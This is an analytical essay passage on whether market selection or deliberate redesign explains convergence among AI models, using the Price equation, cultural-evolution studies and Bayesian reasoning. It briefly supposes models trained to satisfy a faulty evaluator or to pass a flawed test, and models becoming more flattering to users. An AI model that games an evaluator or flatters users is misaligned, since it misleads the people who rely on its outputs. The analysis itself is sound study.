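Selection can still increase likeness in a looser sense. When A's share grows to 70%, the chance that two random users have different models falls from 50% to 42%. Selection can also remove outliers. If three developers score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, the average gap between them is 0.4. If the third goes out of business, the gap falls to 0.1, even though neither remaining developer has changed. Such exits could affect any study in which the set of companies changes, but they cannot explain convergence among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have all stayed in the market.

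New companies complicate the calculation further. Frank describes an extension of the equation that covers members of a population with no ancestors in the earlier population. If a newcomer with a score of 0.9 takes 10% of a market whose average was 0.50, and nothing else changes, the average rises by 0.04 without any selection or retraining.

### Why a steady trend is not enough

A biologist who sees a body shape become steadily more streamlined can usually infer selection, because DNA copying doesn't favor any direction of change and the transmission term is therefore close to zero. But people who copy a song or a tool tend to change it in particular directions. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) shows how much this matters with a simulation of 1,000 singers over 20 generations. Each singer learned from five singers in the previous generation,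 and the trait was how unpredictable a song was.

In the first version, singers with simpler songs attracted more learners, so selection simplified the songs. In the second, learners chose their teachers at random but forgot details and replaced them with something more obvious. In the third, singers of difficult songs gained prestige and attracted more learners, but the learners simplified the songs so much that songs still became simpler overall. The three graphs of average song complexity look almost identical, although selection caused the trend in the first version, was absent from the second and opposed the trend in the third.

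Nettle concludes that researchers can identify selection in culture only by measuring fitness. The same caution applies to AI development, because engineers change models in a chosen direction far more deliberately than a forgetful singer changes a tune. A trait could rise steadily across all developers' models whether customers want it, don't care about it or mildly dislike it.

There is some direct evidence that changes in AI models have a common direction. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced which ones people had adapted from which. If adaptations were random, two models with the same parent would usually differ more from each other than from the parent, because each would have changed independently. The paper found that such models resembled each other more than they resembled their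 parent, so their makers must have tended to make the same changes. For instance, models moved from supporting many languages towards supporting only English.

The comparison used the models' published descriptions, not their behaviour. People increasingly write those descriptions with templates and automatic tools, which may explain some of the likeness between siblings. Laufer and colleagues also suggest that the drift to English reflects a large market for English-language products. If so, customers influenced the models by affecting what developers chose to build, and that influence belongs in the transmission term.

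### Darwinian and Lamarckian change

Jean-Baptiste Lamarck proposed a theory of evolution before Darwin. People mostly remember his claim that offspring inherit what their parents acquired, but he also thought that organisms change in the direction of their needs. Nettle places such directed change in the transmission term. Darwin saw that well-designed organisms could arise even if that term were zero. Nettle would therefore reserve "Darwinian" for cases where selection produces much of the design.

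By that standard, AI development looks mostly Lamarckian, since teams build their fixes directly into the next model. The comparison with domestication hides this difference, because keeping the tamest puppies for breeding works through the selection term, while retraining a model works through the transmission term.

Lo and Zhao give an example of how much the difference matters for speed. The environment changes, and only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that now works best. The simulated populations needed the following number of generations, on average, to eliminate 99% of the resulting loss in growth:

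| Kind of change | Generations |
|---|---|
| Darwinian: behaviour stays fixed within each line | 145 |
| Lamarckian: each generation learns a tenth of what remains and passes it on | 22 |
| Agent-directed: each generation also tries out one variant before learning | 6.2 |

The exact numbers depend on the chosen settings. The more important result for the dispute is that learning produces convergence while weakening selection. As the other individuals learn, they become more like the well-adapted ones, which then lose their advantage in growth.

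The mathematics of selection leads to the same conclusion. Harris derives a version of the Price equation in which the trait is fitness itself, so the selection term is the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness. When every model is equally fit, the variance is zero and selection stops.

In another version of Lo and Zhao's model, learners settle on a suboptimal behaviour because a faulty evaluator rewards it, and searching harder only makes them settle on it sooner. Selection then favours the individuals that did not follow the evaluator, but the correction can be extremely slow if the evaluator is only slightly wrong. Similarly, if several developers trained their models to pass the same flawed test, the models could come to share a trait that loses customers for all of the developers.

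### Selection below the level of the company

Defenders of the selection explanation can reply that the example of A and B counts the wrong things. Gardner points out that any claim about selection has to name its unit, meaning the things that spread or die out. The example counts companies' models, but the unit could be a training method or a feature.

Suppose companies A and B each have 25 product teams, and a company's score is the share of its teams that use a certain training method. Twenty of A's teams use it, so A scores 0.8, and five of B's teams use it, so B scores 0.2. Six more of B's teams then see that the method works and adopt it, which raises B's score to 11/25, or 0.44.

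The same events give a different result if the unit is the method. The number of teams using it has risen from 25 to 31 out of 50, or from 50% to 62%. The method therefore has a fitness of 31/25 = 1.24, and the alternative has a fitness of 19/25 = 0.76. The whole rise of 0.12 in the method's share now counts as selection.

Frank shows that one can always divide the transmission term further in this way, into selection among the members of a group and changes in the members themselves. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) adds that the best way to divide the total depends on the problem and partly on preference. We therefore can't say whether B's change was selection until we specify what was being selected.

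The reply shows that a company's redesign may involve selection, but not that it was market selection. If B's teams adopted the method because it did better on an internal test, engineers chose it, and customers may not have noticed.

Counting also works better for some traits than for others. Nettle repeats Godfrey-Smith's remark that if there are too many parents, there are no parents at all. A published training method usually has one origin, and researchers can trace who adopted it. A cheerful tone that a model picked up from billions of web pages has no identifiable parents whose offspring could be counted.

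According to *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation*, Godfrey-Smith also argued that the more transmission depends on intelligence, the less Darwinian the process is. But he thought selection was still important over longer periods, because once a useful trait is common, more people can discover the next improvement to it. Reasoning before answering may have developed this way, since many more engineers were working on reasoning models after several companies had them. Selection could then have influenced which inventions came later, even if engineers made each one deliberately.

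### Copying what succeeds and copying what is visible

Whether copying counts as selection depends on why people copy. *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour* distinguishes imitating successful individuals, which can work much like natural selection, from copying more or less at random, which resembles genetic drift. Drift is change by chance, and it is strongest in small populations, so a trait could spread by luck to all of the handful of leading developers.

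Developers might also copy whatever most of their rivals do. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* gives a formula for this. If a share *x* of the population has a trait, the probability that a newcomer adopts it is

*P* = *x*^*f* / (*x*^*f* + (1 − *x*)^*f*)

where *f* measures conformity. If 60% have the trait and *f* is 1, a newcomer adopts it 60% of the time and its share stays the same. If *f* is 2, the newcomer adopts it 69% of the time. Even with *f* at 1.1, the trait that was most common at the start eventually reaches everyone, whether or not it is any good. Complete convergence can therefore happen without any advantage at all.

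*Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* points out that if people mostly copied the majority, small innovations would never catch on, however useful they were. Agent features such as computer use and skills each started with one leading developer and spread to the others. Copying the majority cannot explain how they began to spread, though it might explain why the last few companies adopted them.

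Another possibility is that people copy a trait for its own sake. *Formalising prestige bias* gives the example of someone who prefers larger tennis rackets, no matter who owns them. An engineer who reads about a training method and adopts it because the results look good is doing the same. By contrast, *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* describes people who learn from whoever is best at fishing or growing yams, and who may also pick up that person's unrelated habits. A company that copied ChatGPT because it was the market leader might also copy its use of bullet points.

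Researchers could test these possibilities with a list of every feature that developers launched in a given year, including the failures. For each feature they would record how much publicity it got, how well it did on public tests, how fast the product grew afterwards, and when rivals copied it. Each motive for copying would leave a different pattern:

- If commercial success drives copying, growth should predict which features rivals copy, even among features with equal publicity. Rivals should also wait until the growth is visible.
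- If visibility drives it, rivals should copy well-publicised failures about as readily as successes.
- If engineers copy what they judge to be good, test results should predict copying better than growth does.

Copying counts as market selection to the extent that developers copy features that have already succeeded in the market. The launch dates of agent features give little evidence of this so far, because rivals followed so quickly, though they may have responded to early signs of success such as downloads.

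### Can the theory fail?

Hendrycks considers retention satisfied if new AIs develop by "being influenced by earlier generations in any way", and he counts imitation as part of a system's fitness. Under these definitions, any trait that spreads is both retained and fit. For example, whichever of flattery or bluntness becomes more common counts as the fit trait. Convergence cannot support a theory this broad because no outcome could contradict it.

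The main rival to selection has the same weakness. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, argue that models based on selection leave out how actively people rebuild what they learn. They explain cultural change through "attraction", the tendency of the changes people make in rebuilding to lead towards certain forms. But *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* argues that the factors of attraction include everything that could produce such a tendency, so the idea covers every case of cultural change. The claim that developers converge on what works would also fit any outcome if "what works" means whatever they ended up building.

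Evidence can contradict claims narrower than the broad theory of market selection. One such claim is that memory features spread between assistants because the first assistant to have one gained users from the others. Usage figures could contradict this, as long as researchers measure growth before rivals copy the feature and do not count the copying itself as success. The broad theory is still useful for generating such claims, but the evidence has to come from testing each one.

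### What an observation is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should change someone's mind. For a person who starts with even odds on strong market selection, the probability after an observation is

*P*(selection, given the observation) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

where *a* is the probability of the observation under strong selection and *b* is its probability without it. The numbers that follow are illustrations, not estimates.

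Suppose convergence has a 90% chance of occurring under strong selection and an 80% chance without it, because shared training data and good engineering would usually make the models alike anyway. Then seeing convergence raises the probability of strong selection from 50% to 53% (0.9/1.7). An observation with a 50% chance under strong selection and a 10% chance without it would raise that probability from 50% to 83% (0.5/0.6). The second observation is much better evidence, even though strong selection would produce it less often, because it would seldom occur otherwise.

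It would take 14 independent examples of the weak kind of convergence to equal one of the strong kind, and traits that came from the same source are not independent. A failure to converge would be more informative than another weak example, because on the same numbers it would lower the probability of selection from 50% to 33%.

The two sides mostly disagree about *b*. Someone who thinks developers would have built very different models without market pressure might set *b* at 0.3 instead of 0.8, and convergence would then raise the probability to 75%. The right value also varies by trait. *b* must be close to 1 for coding skill, since every developer wants it and knows how to train for it. For a trait that developers try to remove and that no shared source would supply, *b* could be very low, so convergence would be strong evidence for selection.

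### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

Good tests look for something that one explanation predicts and the others make unlikely.

**A trait spreads against developers' stated aims.** Flattery is the obvious candidate, because developers say they do not want it. But training on human approval could also make every model more flattering. To point to selection instead, a more flattering model would first have to gain users, and rivals' next models would then have to become more flattering even though their developers were still trying to prevent it.

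**A trait appears in models with separate data.** If two developers used no common text, teacher model or graders but served the same customers, and their models developed the same unusual habit, shared sources could not easily explain it. No two large developers are so separate, but researchers could train small models on separate text and then adjust each one using ratings from the same group of users. If the habit appeared only after this adjustment, the users' preferences would be enough to produce it. The experiment would still leave open whether competition between companies produces such habits in practice.

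If one company builds a tutor for children and another builds a legal assistant on the same base model, market selection should gradually make the two products differ in the traits their customers care about. Traits that stay the same in both for years are more likely to come from the base model.

If a trait also appears in models that nobody sells, market selection may not be needed to explain it. Such models include those that companies train purely for research and the OLMo models, which the non-profit institute Ai2 gives away. The OLMo 3 base model often uses some of the same metaphors as Meta's and Alibaba's base models, and it acquired them without having paying customers. This test works best for base models, because non-profit developers also borrow post-training methods and data from companies, so their post-trained models could inherit traits that the market had selected earlier.

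**Customers change what they want.** If businesses started demanding shorter answers while private users did not, models sold to businesses should become terser than the rest. A developer that foresaw the demand might shorten its models' answers before losing any customers, so researchers would need to check whether slower developers lost customers before they changed their models.

The most direct approach would be to calculate both terms of the Price equation for real products. *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution* applies the equation to the rules of online communities, which shows that it can be used on organisations as well as organisms. It treats the second term as random change, which would be a mistake for AI, where much of that change is deliberate redesign. The calculation would need usage figures that companies keep confidential,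 but an outside auditor could collect them and publish only the two totals.
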